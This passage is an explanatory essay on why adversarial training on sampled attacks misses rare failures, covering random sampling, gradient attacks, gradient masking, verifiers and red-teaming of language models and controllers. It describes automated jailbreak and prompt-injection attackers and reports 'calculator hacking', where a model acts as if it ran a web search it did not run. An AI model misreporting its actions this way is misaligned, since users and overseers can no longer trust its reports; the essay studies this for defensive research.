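# Why adversarial training on sampled attacks can miss unsafe behaviour, and what might find the rest

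## What is adversarial training, and where do its examples come from?

In adversarial training, developers try to make a machine-learning model more reliable by searching for inputs on which it fails and training it to handle them correctly. Researchers first tried it on image classifiers in the early 2010s. Companies now use it to harden chatbots and web-browsing agents, and engineers use it on neural networks that control robots and vehicles.

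Adversarial training exists because ordinary training corrects only the mistakes that turn up in the training data. A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them to lower the loss, a score that is high when the output is wrong. If a rare mistake never turns up in the data, it doesn't raise the loss and training doesn't correct it, so someone has to look for it.

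### The loop

One round of adversarial training goes like this:

1. Search for inputs on which the current model fails.
2. Label them, which means establishing what the model should have done.
3. Train the model on them, usually mixed with ordinary data so that it keeps its other abilities.
4. Search again, since the retrained model is a different model and may fail in new places.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) ran this loop with mostly human attackers. They wanted a story generator that never describes a character being injured, so they trained a classifier to filter out injurious sentences. The failure they cared about was the classifier passing an injurious sentence as safe. They trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction. Contractors then typed snippets into a web page until they found one that they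 believed was injurious but that the classifier gave an injury score below 0.05. This produced 1,492 training examples, of which labellers marked only 46% as injurious. In the next round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

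Ziegler and colleagues say that adversarial training gives the model a reason to avoid catastrophic failures if the attacks "sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs". Ensuring this coverage is the hard part.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they found that a change too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give a wrong answer, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. They also mixed a pool of these examples into the training data of a small network that read handwritten digits, continually replacing part of the pool with new ones. The network's error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with a standard penalty on large weights. They saw this improvement only when they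 also attacked the outputs of the network's inner layers.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this slow search with a single fast step, so they could keep generating new attacks during training. Adversarial training reduced a digit classifier's error rate on test images attacked this way from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The formula that most later work starts from is due to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

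```
min over θ of  E(x,y)~D [ max over δ in S of  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

Here x is an input, such as an image, and y is its correct label. D is the distribution these pairs come from, and E(x,y)~D means the average over it. The attacker picks a change δ from the allowed set S and adds it to the input. L is the loss of a model with parameters θ on the changed input.

In the inner max, the attacker looks for the allowed change to one input that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer min, the trainer chooses parameters that keep these worst losses small on average. If the whole expression were close to zero, hardly any allowed attack could succeed, whichever method the attacker used.

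Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice an attack algorithm searches for it and returns the worst input it finds, which may not be the worst there is. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points for individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that a good gradient search gets close to the maximum, but granted that isolated inputs with a much higher loss might exist. A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. Proof requires a verifier, a program that either proves that a network meets its requirement on all inputs in a set, returns a failure, or gives up.

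### What counts as a failure

By convention, the attacker in the min-max formula changes an image and the label stays the same. If the attacker replaced a photo of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier would be right to change its output. Researchers therefore let the attacker alter each pixel only slightly and assume that the true label does not change. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the result as a "heuristic labeler" that copies labels from nearby points. Nobody has to label the altered images, which is a large part of why adversarial training became popular for images.

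The image convention does not suit a chatbot. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Position* that a model should never output instructions for causing harm, whatever the input. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement output safety and contrasts it with label invariance, the requirement in image research that a small change to an image leave its label the same. Under output safety, the allowed inputs include every text that anyone could type, rather than only a small box around each training image. An altered image can also keep the original's label, whereas a person or another model has to judge whether a chatbot's output is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition and that the judging models make mistakes. A commenter on the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* noted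 that adversarial training in general needs both a model of what the attacker may do and true labels.

A robot's controller must keep the robot away from obstacles in every state it can be in, so the allowed set is the whole input space, as it is for chatbots. Unsafe behaviour is easier to check for in controllers than in chatbots, because a program can measure the distance to an obstacle.

What the program checks against is a specification, a precise statement of what the model must never do on a given set of inputs. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, describe it as a relation that must hold between a network's inputs and outputs. A toy network makes this and a few related terms concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, so that its input space is a square with sides of length 1. Its output is

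```
ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1.9)
```

where ReLU is a function, common in neural networks, that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The specification is that the output must never be above zero. At the centre of the square the inputs add up to 1, the output is zero and all is well. At x1 = 0.98 and x2 = 0.97 the sum is 1.95 and the output is 0.05. That point is a counterexample, a single input on which the model breaks the specification.

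All the counterexamples lie in a triangle in the top right corner of the square, with corners at (0.9, 1), (1, 0.9) and (1, 1). Its two short sides are 0.1 long, so its area is 0.1 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.005. This triangle is an unsafe region, meaning a connected part of the input space in which every input is a counterexample.

The violation rate is the share of the input space's volume made up of counterexamples, and here it is 0.5%. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* as the number of inputs that break the specification divided by the number that the specification covers. For continuous inputs, *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses volume instead of a count. Marzari and colleagues illustrate the measure with a toy network on the same square that breaks its specification on 87.7% of the inputs, so almost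 any search would find a failure. Volume gives every part of the input space equal weight, but real inputs aren't spread evenly, and a controller may spend most of its time in a tiny corner of the space.

### Where the examples come from

The simplest search draws inputs at random and needs no knowledge of the model. It works well on failures that fill large regions of the input space, like those in the second toy network, but poorly on small ones. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. In their tests on images of digits, a network still classified 51% correctly after heavy random noise had made them hardly readable to a person. Deliberate changes many times smaller reduced its accuracy to zero.

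Random noise is a poor training signal too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on noisy images, which then misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of gradient attacks, about the same as a classifier without that training. They attribute this to random changes to the pixels tending to cancel out, while changes in the right direction on every pixel add up.

A gradient attack finds that direction. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it makes the loss go up. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel once, by the same small amount, in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack, does so repeatedly in smaller steps:

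```
x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign( ∇x L(θ, x_now, y) ) )
```

∇x L is the gradient, and sign keeps only whether it is positive or negative at each pixel. The step size is α. Π stands for projection, which replaces any point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For digits, whose pixels run from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues started at a random point within 0.3 of the original image in every pixel and took 40 steps of 0.01. A network trained on the resulting images still classified 89.3% of the test digits correctly under their strongest PGD attack. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the figure was 45.8%, so training on examples made this way did not guarantee a robust model.

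PGD can find failures that random sampling would practically never hit, if the attacker has the model's parameters and the loss slopes towards the failure from the search's starting point. It is harder to use on text because a word can't be changed by 0.01. Rando and colleagues judge gradient-based search over text to be extremely inefficient and close to random search, and the inputs it does find tend to be gibberish that no ordinary user would type.

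Red teaming is the deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a model misbehave. Human red teamers add role-play, persuasion and long conversations that build up to a request gradually. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, came with a public collection of 38,961 such attacks. Among models trained on human feedback, the larger ones were harder to break, which could mean that they had fewer failures or only that the attackers were worse at finding them. Companies still recruit outsiders for this work. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak (get past the safety training of) models from leading AI companies. Human red teaming is slow, and people only try what occurs to them. Even with the word-suggestion tool, Ziegler and colleagues'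 contractors needed 13 minutes on average for one successful attack on the first classifier.

Language models can write hundreds of thousands of attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions for a chatbot, then used a classifier to pick out the offensive answers. Of 500,000 questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive answer. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacking model for success, and its success rate rose above 40%. But 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Most of its questions exploited the same weakness. An attacker can therefore have a high success rate but low coverage, which is the share of unsafe inputs, or of kinds of failure, that a search has reached. Successful attacks are also left out of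 the training data if the classifier doesn't recognise the answers as offensive.

More recent attackers read the target's reply and revise the prompt. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that these attackers need no access to the target's internals and produce ordinary conversation. They also suit adaptive attacks, which someone designs or retrains against the defended model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such an attacker, aimed at a web-browsing agent. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page. According to a statement quoted by ITPro, a technology news site, the company continually trains new versions of the agent against this attacker, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently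 fail". This is the four-step loop with almost no human involvement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that OpenAI used an in-house attacker, GPT-Red, to harden its model GPT-5.6, and that GPT-Red works too well to release. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best attacks often came from human experts and that optimisation could not find them, but the gap between human and automated attackers has probably narrowed since then.

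### How a failure survives

A model may still fail on some inputs after many rounds of adversarial training, possibly because no search reached those inputs. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) describes this for controllers. A gradient search explores the area around its starting points and may find no violation while unsafe states remain elsewhere, so training has no examples of them to correct.

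The other possibility is that the search found failures and the model learned to handle them, but what it learned was too narrow. Mądry and colleagues saw this when they trained networks on one-step attacks that could change the input by a large amount. The networks fitted those examples but had no resistance to PGD, even though both attacks were limited to the same set of changes.

Hu and colleagues make a related distinction for language models. Training can fail to find the worst change near a given prompt, or its prompts can be a poor sample of what people write. They think current methods handle the first problem fairly well but neglect the second, so a model refuses an elaborate optimised attack but answers the same request in the past tense. This example belongs under both headings, because no search had produced the past-tense prompt and training on present-tense prompts did not carry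 over to it.

A search that misses failures and training that doesn't generalise are separate problems and need different fixes. A stronger search won't fix a model that learns only the particular inputs it is given. A failure that nobody finds does no harm if training on similar inputs removes it. For example, adversarial training cut the error of Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier to 17.9% on attacks made from test images, none of which it had trained on.

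## How often does random sampling miss a rare failure?

Suppose that a share p of all inputs make a model fail, and a tester draws inputs at random. One draw misses the failures with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, so that no draw affects another, these probabilities multiply, and the chance that n draws all miss is

```
(1 − p)^n
```

In the toy network with two inputs, the unsafe corner takes up 0.5% of the square, so p = 0.005. A hundred random draws all miss it with probability 0.995^100, or about 0.61. A thousand draws all miss it with probability of about 0.007. If a developer adds 100 random points to each round of adversarial training, those points will usually include no example of the failure.

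The formula also works backwards. A tester who has seen no failure in n draws can ask how large p might still be. The usual answer is the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

```
p ≈ 3 / n
```

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit on p at 95% confidence, meaning that if p were any larger, a clean sample would come up less than 5% of the time. A hundred clean draws from the toy network show only that p is probably below 3%, which is six times its true value. The tester needs about 600 draws to have a 95% chance of hitting the corner. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a service that estimates how many records in a database match a description. The service uses the same reasoning at 90% confidence,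 where the limit is 2.303/n, so it can show "fewer than" some number instead of zero when a sample contains no match.

A sample with no failures looks the same whether failures are rare or absent. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes experiments in which tools were meant to fail at random. At the three lowest failure rates, no tool failed in any of the 90 groups of trials because the groups were too small. On a graph, this would have looked like an effect that shrinks to zero as failures get rarer.

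### More inputs

The corner of the toy network is easy to find because there are only two inputs. Give the network d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and let its output be ReLU(x1 + … + xd − (d − 0.1)). It still fails only when all the inputs are close to 1, or more exactly when the amounts by which they fall short of 1 add up to less than 0.1. The volume of this corner is

```
0.1^d / d!
```

where d! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d. To see why, write down the running totals of the shortfalls: the first one, the first two together, and so on. These are d numbers between 0 and 0.1 in increasing order. Numbers in that range fill a cube of volume 0.1^d, and only one of the d! ways to order them is increasing.

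| Inputs | Share of the input space that is unsafe | Draws for a 95% chance of one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 600 |
| 3 | 0.00017 | 18,000 |
| 5 | 8 in 100 million | 36 million |
| 10 | 3 in 10^17 | 10^17 |

At a million draws per second, finding the failure with ten inputs would take more than 3,000 years of random sampling, but someone who thought to set every input to 1 would find it on the first try.

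Some unsafe regions don't shrink like this. If the network failed whenever x1 was above 0.995, regardless of the other inputs, the share would stay at 0.5% with ten inputs or ten thousand. Random sampling becomes ineffective when a failure requires many inputs to fall within certain ranges at once.

Images have thousands of inputs, and the small changes that fool image classifiers do need many pixels to line up. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, worked out the odds for the simplest case, an image that lies at distance ε from a flat boundary between two classes. If a tester draws a random change of size up to δ, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

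```
½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2)
```

A CIFAR10 photograph has 3,072 numbers. Even if the random changes can be up to five times as large as the smallest harmful one, the formula gives a 3 in 10^28 chance that a single draw is harmful.

Sutton and colleagues then tested real networks, each trained to distinguish two kinds of CIFAR10 photograph. A gradient attack fooled the typical network on 90% of test images. The team gave each of these vulnerable images 2,000 random changes up to five times as large as the successful attack, and only 2.6% of the images were ever misclassified. With changes up to ten times as large, the share rose to 41%, far more than the formula allows. Either the real boundaries are curved or the attack had overlooked smaller harmful changes. On larger photographs from ImageNet, changes up to ten times as large fooled one standard network on only 2.5% of vulnerable images and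 another on 1.4%. Random noise can find some of these failures, but only with changes much larger than an attacker needs, and less often on bigger images. Adding noise during training gave little protection against the attacks and made the networks much less accurate.

### A million tests and a billion uses

If a model goes through a million tests without a failure, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 3 in a million, or up to 3,000 failures over a billion uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn that a model can seem safe in a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

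At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an older model, have a new model write the next reply, and count how often that model misbehaves. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, its chance of appearing is about 10%.

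The rule of three also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. The rule would put the limit at 0.0004% of conversations. They set it at 0.003%, because they assume they would be sure to notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds. At just under that limit, a billion conversations could include nearly 30,000 cases of an unnoticed misbehaviour.

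The tests also have to resemble real use. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, so running more simulated conversations would not have corrected it.

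A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so chance affects the output as well as the choice of input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models without any jailbreak. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Most of that rise could come from errors by the judging model if it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000. But for another model, Olmo-3-7B, the same judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests, so its mistakes are probably rarer than that. A red team that tries each prompt only once will miss many prompts that sometimes produce harmful answers.

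### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind had faced the same problem years earlier. Their 2018 paper, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied agents, meaning programs that act in an environment, on two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent drove a racing car around randomly shaped tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the second, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose and failed if the body fell.

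Each task had five trained agents. The median driving agent crashed about once in 1,000 episodes (an episode is one run from start to finish), and the median humanoid fell about once in 110,000. Training a humanoid took somewhat less than 300,000 episodes, but a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the median one fall at least once. Testing usually gets far fewer episodes than training. With 30,000 episodes, the tester would see no falls about three times in four.

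To find failures faster, Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict from the starting conditions whether the agent would fail. This network needs examples of failure, and the finished agent hardly ever fails. Earlier versions of the agent fail much more often, so the team used the failures already recorded during training. They left out records from the very start of training, when the agents failed all the time. They also gave the network data on how far training had progressed and how much random noise had been added to the agent's actions.

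The team drew 1,000 random tracks for a driving agent, or 10,000 random poses for a humanoid, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The median driving agent failed after 5 episodes and the median humanoid after 33. Random testing needed a median of 198 times as many episodes for the driving agents and 3,100 times as many for the humanoids.

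These figures count only the episodes the team ran. To pick 33 poses for the humanoid, the predictor scored about 330,000, three times as many as random testing would have tried. Including the time to train the predictor, the method reduced computing time 27-fold for driving and 61-fold for the humanoid. The number of episodes matters more for a real car, because each run needs a vehicle and a human test driver.

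Finding one failure is also easier than measuring how often an agent fails. Uesato and colleagues used the same predictor to estimate failure rates, giving less weight to the risky starts they had deliberately favoured. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, they needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding one failure. A search can stop at the agent's weakest spot, but estimating a failure rate requires covering all the places where the agent fails, as does adversarial training.

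They also started each finished humanoid agent from the poses that had made it fall during training. This usually found a fall sooner than random testing did, after a median of about 10,000 episodes. But one of the five agents had learned to survive all of those poses and still fell from others that had not made it fall before.

Random testing couldn't show which agent was most reliable. The team compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of them had never fallen, so the tester had no way to choose among them. Using tests guided by the predictor, the team found a version that was more than three times as reliable. The failure rate went up and down during training, so this version was not the last one saved.

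Uesato and colleagues' method depends on earlier, weaker agents failing in similar ways to the finished one. They say it is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like those of the earlier agents.

### Twenty-five agents without a collision

*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares ordinary testing with a verifier. In its main experiment, agents move across a grid one cell at a time, towards a target and around randomly placed obstacles. An agent has eight inputs: two for its own position, with noise added, two for the target's position, and four sensors that show whether an obstacle is on each side. The specification forbids moving towards an obstacle that a sensor reports. On this grid, an agent that always obeys the specification can't collide, so a violation rate of zero would prove it safe.

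The researchers trained agents from five random seeds, which set a network's initial parameters, and saved five versions from each. They tested each of the 25 agents for 500 episodes, or about 120,000 actions, and saw no collisions. Then they ran ProVe, a verifier that keeps splitting the input space into smaller boxes until it can label them safe or unsafe. It found violations in all the agents, with rates between 0.05% and 0.09% for the five seeds. When the researchers placed the agents close to these violations, the collision rate rose from zero to 1.1% for one seed and to between 1.8% and 2.1% for the others.

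They conclude that a verifier can find failures that even extensive random sampling cannot, but the numbers don't quite support that. If 0.05% of the inputs are unsafe, 120,000 uniform draws should hit an unsafe one about 60 times. The chance of no hits is about 1 in 10^26.

The paper's tables give the rates without units, but they must be percentages, because some values for a second task are as high as 2.8 and a fraction can't be larger than 1. Reading 0.05 as a fraction would only make the puzzle worse, because 120,000 draws should then produce 6,000 hits.

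The sampling procedure explains much more. The paper describes the collision rate as the result of "randomly sampling from the entire state space", but the test consisted of episodes. In an episode, each state depends on the agent's earlier actions, so the states are neither uniformly distributed nor independent. If states were drawn uniformly, at least one of the four obstacle sensors would detect an obstacle 15 times out of 16. But an agent crossing an open part of the grid may see no obstacle for many steps, and it can't break the specification on those steps.

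There are other reasons to distrust the figure of 120,000. In 5% to 9% of the episodes, the agent neither collided nor succeeded but looped endlessly, using up actions in the same few cells. (The success rates of 91% to 95% also seem inconsistent with the stated rule of keeping only agents that reached 95%.) The grid is also only eight cells wide, and reaching the target is supposed to end the run, so a successful episode should take about a dozen moves, not the stated 200 to 300. Either the agents continued after reaching the target or most episodes were much shorter than stated.

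The experiment shows that normal operation hardly ever took these agents into their unsafe regions. Uniform random sampling of the inputs would probably have found the violations easily, since at a violation rate of 0.05%, about 6,000 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Volume and visits

The violation rate measures the fraction of the input space that is unsafe, but the chance of failure in use depends on how often the model's inputs fall in the unsafe regions. In the toy network's square, a robot that stays near the centre may never enter the unsafe corner, while one that charges there enters it every evening.

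Successive actions are closely related, so it is safer to count episodes than actions. By the rule of three, 500 episodes without a collision only rule out a collision rate above about 0.6% per episode. If the 120,000 actions on the grid had been independent, the same rule would have ruled out a rate above 0.0025% per action, which is at least twenty times smaller than the unsafe share of the volume.

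Neither measure can replace the other. Some combinations of inputs never occur in practice, so a violation there harms nobody. Others are rare during testing but become common when the robot moves to a different building. The collisions near the violations show that at least some of the unsafe inputs belong to situations the simulator can produce. However, the 2% collision rate isn't an estimate of the rate in use, because the researchers deliberately chose dangerous starting points.

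Adversarial training needs failures to train on. A developer would have found none in the recorded episodes but at least 60 or so in the same number of uniform draws, though some of those might be situations that never arise.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a simulated wheeled robot that must reach a target without a map. It has 17 inputs, 15 of them distances measured by laser. This time ordinary testing did find collisions, in 1% to 2% of runs. The violation rates were between 0.8% and 2.8%, and the robots collided in 17% to 23% of runs near the violations. The specifications cover only some of the ways this robot can collide, so even a violation rate of zero would not have proved it safe. Agents trained with a different learning algorithm gave similar results, with violation rates of 1.0% to 6.5% and collision rates of 12% to 34% near the violations.

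So the robot with 17 inputs had larger unsafe regions, as a share of the space, than the grid agents with eight. These regions evidently don't shrink as inputs are added, as the corner of the toy network does. Perhaps these failures depend on a few of the laser readings and don't require every input to be in a particular range.

### Unsafe regions that move

The team also mapped the violations on the grid for five agents that differed only in their random seed. All five had done equally well in testing, but some had many more violations than others, and in different places. The wheeled robots differed in the same way. When the researchers started four of them near the violations of a fifth, the four collided in only 1% to 3% of runs, about as often as in ordinary testing. Failures gathered from one agent are therefore of little use for testing or training another.

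Larger networks had higher violation rates. On the grid, the average rose from 0.09% for the smallest networks to 0.20% for the largest. For the wheeled robot, it rose from 1.7% to 4.6%. Each average comes from only four agents, and the robot's ranges overlap heavily for all sizes except the largest. The choice of activation function, the simple function such as ReLU that a network applies in each layer, made no consistent difference.

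Unsafe regions also move while a single agent trains. The researchers mapped one agent's violations every 20 updates near the end of its training, when its test results had levelled off. Between updates 440 and 500, the violation rate fell from 0.069 to 0.029 in one cell near the bottom left of the grid and rose from 0.001 to 0.034 in another near the top right. Consecutive maps look alike, but the map from update 440 would have been a poor guide to the violations at update 500.

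The researchers infer that repairing one unsafe region could open another elsewhere, possibly without end. They may be right, but they didn't test this. The agent was going through ordinary training, and nobody was trying to remove its violations. The maps do show that a list of failures goes out of date as training continues. But the unsafe regions can't move completely in every task, because Uesato and colleagues used the falls of half-trained humanoids to find the falls of fully trained ones.

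## Why can a gradient search report no failure where one exists?

A gradient attack on the toy network with two inputs usually stays at its starting point. Take the network's output, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9), as the loss. Outside the unsafe corner, x1 + x2 − 1.9 is negative, so the output is zero and stays zero when either input changes a little. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign, doesn't move. It finds a failure only if it starts inside the corner, so, like random sampling, it needs about 600 random starts for a 95% chance of finding one. With ten inputs, neither method has a realistic chance.

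The search finds the failure if the attacker leaves out the ReLU when computing the gradient. The quantity to increase is then x1 + x2 − 1.9, and its gradient points towards the corner from everywhere in the square. From the centre, with steps of 0.05, the search reaches (1, 1) in ten steps. The network is the same in both cases, so the first search's clean result was no evidence about whether the network was safe.

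### Peaks with small basins

Even where the gradient is useful, it only shows which direction increases the loss from the current point. PGD climbs to a nearby peak of the loss and stops. The starting points that lead to a given peak make up its basin. If a failure sits on a peak with a small basin, most searches will end on another peak, which may be too low to count as a failure.

The 100,000 restarts by Mądry and colleagues ended on peaks of similar height that were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set. The loss dipped along the straight line between two peaks but stayed well above its value at a random point. So each image had many separate peaks around it, all about equally bad for the network. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

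By the rule of three, if none of 100,000 random starts reaches an unusually high peak, the basins of all such peaks together probably fill less than 3 in 100,000 of the allowed set around that image. A basin can fill an even smaller share without being narrow in any one pixel, because an image of a digit has 784 pixels. If a basin covers half the allowed range in 20 of them and the full range in the others, it fills only about a millionth of the allowed set, and 100,000 random starts would miss it about nine times in ten.

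Small differences in height also matter when a peak is close to the point where the classifier changes its answer. One PGD run of 40 steps per image gave the digit network a 6.8% error rate, and 20 runs per image raised this to 9.6%. The single run missed almost three in ten of the errors found with 20 runs. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially against models trained for robustness, because restarts explore more of the input space.

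During training, Mądry and colleagues used only one random starting point per image in each pass through the data. They saw no benefit in more, because the next pass would start from a new random point anyway. This works for peaks whose basins are large enough for at least one of these points to land in.

### Gradients that mislead

The toy network's gradient is zero. In other networks the gradient is large but points in a useless direction, and adversarial training can cause this. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains how this happens when the training attack takes a single gradient step.

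Training lowers the loss on whatever examples the attack produces. The loss can fall because the network becomes robust, so that no allowed change does much harm. It can also fall because the attack becomes weaker, since training adjusts the same parameters that determine the gradient the attack follows. If the loss curves sharply close to each training image, the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the loss further away, and the attack produces weak examples. Tramèr and colleagues compare this second outcome to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

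They found this in a version of Inception v3, a large image classifier, that two members of the team had earlier helped to train on one-step attacks. The table compares its error rate on ImageNet photographs with that of an ordinary Inception v3. All the attacks had the same limit on how much they could change each pixel.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
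| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Under the attack used in training, the trained network was nearly as accurate as it was on unattacked images. Adding a random step before the gradient step removed most of this protection. On the trained network, a random first step also worked better than a gradient first step, so the gradient at the original image was less useful than a random direction. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so the loss wasn't flat there.

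Adversarial training had made the attack itself weaker, rather than simply leading the network to memorise the attacks it had seen. Tramèr and colleagues made one-step attacks with the trained network and with an ordinary one, then tried both sets on a third network that had no adversarial training. The attacks made with the ordinary network caused an error rate of 39.2%, and those made with the trained network caused one of 31.1%.

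Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. A digit classifier trained that way classified over 90% of images correctly under the same attack but only 18% under PGD. Tramèr and colleagues had more success when they took some of the training attacks from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training could not affect. The classifier's highest error rate under attacks computed on networks not used in training fell from 40.8% to about 33%. It was still vulnerable to attackers who had its parameters and took several steps.

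Researchers call this effect gradient masking. A network's designers can also build it in, sometimes without realising. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence's designers had argued that it withstood an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the paper broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits the designers had set on the attacker.

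One of the defences, thermometer encoding, has much the same flaw as the toy network. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row as it was, so there is no gradient to follow. The designers trained a network against an attack they wrote for the encoded images, and the network then classified 80% of CIFAR10 photographs correctly under that attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps between zero and one with a smooth ramp, but only when computing the gradient, which is the same trick as leaving out the toy network's ReLU. Under their attack, accuracy fell to 30%.

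Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 network, which had no such encoding, kept 47% accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attacks. The encoding therefore made adversarial training less effective, and Athalye and colleagues attributed this to the weak attack used in training. They could not reduce the accuracy of the network without the encoding below what Mądry and colleagues had reported, and they concluded that PGD training does not mask gradients.

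Masking often leaves traces, and Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds failures where the gradient attack finds none.
- The attack doesn't always succeed even when it may change the image without limit.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

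"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way To Resist Adversarial Examples" had already reported one of these. Attacks built on a different network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the defended network left it at 80%.

A defence can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers were treating the list of signs as a conclusive test, although it does not cover every case. Automated checks do fairly well on known cases. One in *Auto-ART* (2026) flagged 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, but with so few set-ups the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

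The list is also less useful for controllers. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always fool a classifier by replacing the picture, so an unlimited attack that fails must be faulty. A controller may have no failures, so a search of its whole input space that finds none isn't necessarily faulty. In the toy network with ten inputs, random sampling and the gradient attack would both report no failure.

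### Failures outside the search area

Even a perfect search would miss failures outside the area it covered. Adversarial training on images searches a small box around each training image, and new images lie outside those boxes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested such images in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, using the adversarially trained digit network that Mądry and colleagues had released, which was then one of the most robust. Their gradient attack succeeded 9.7% of the time on ordinary test digits, which are white on black.

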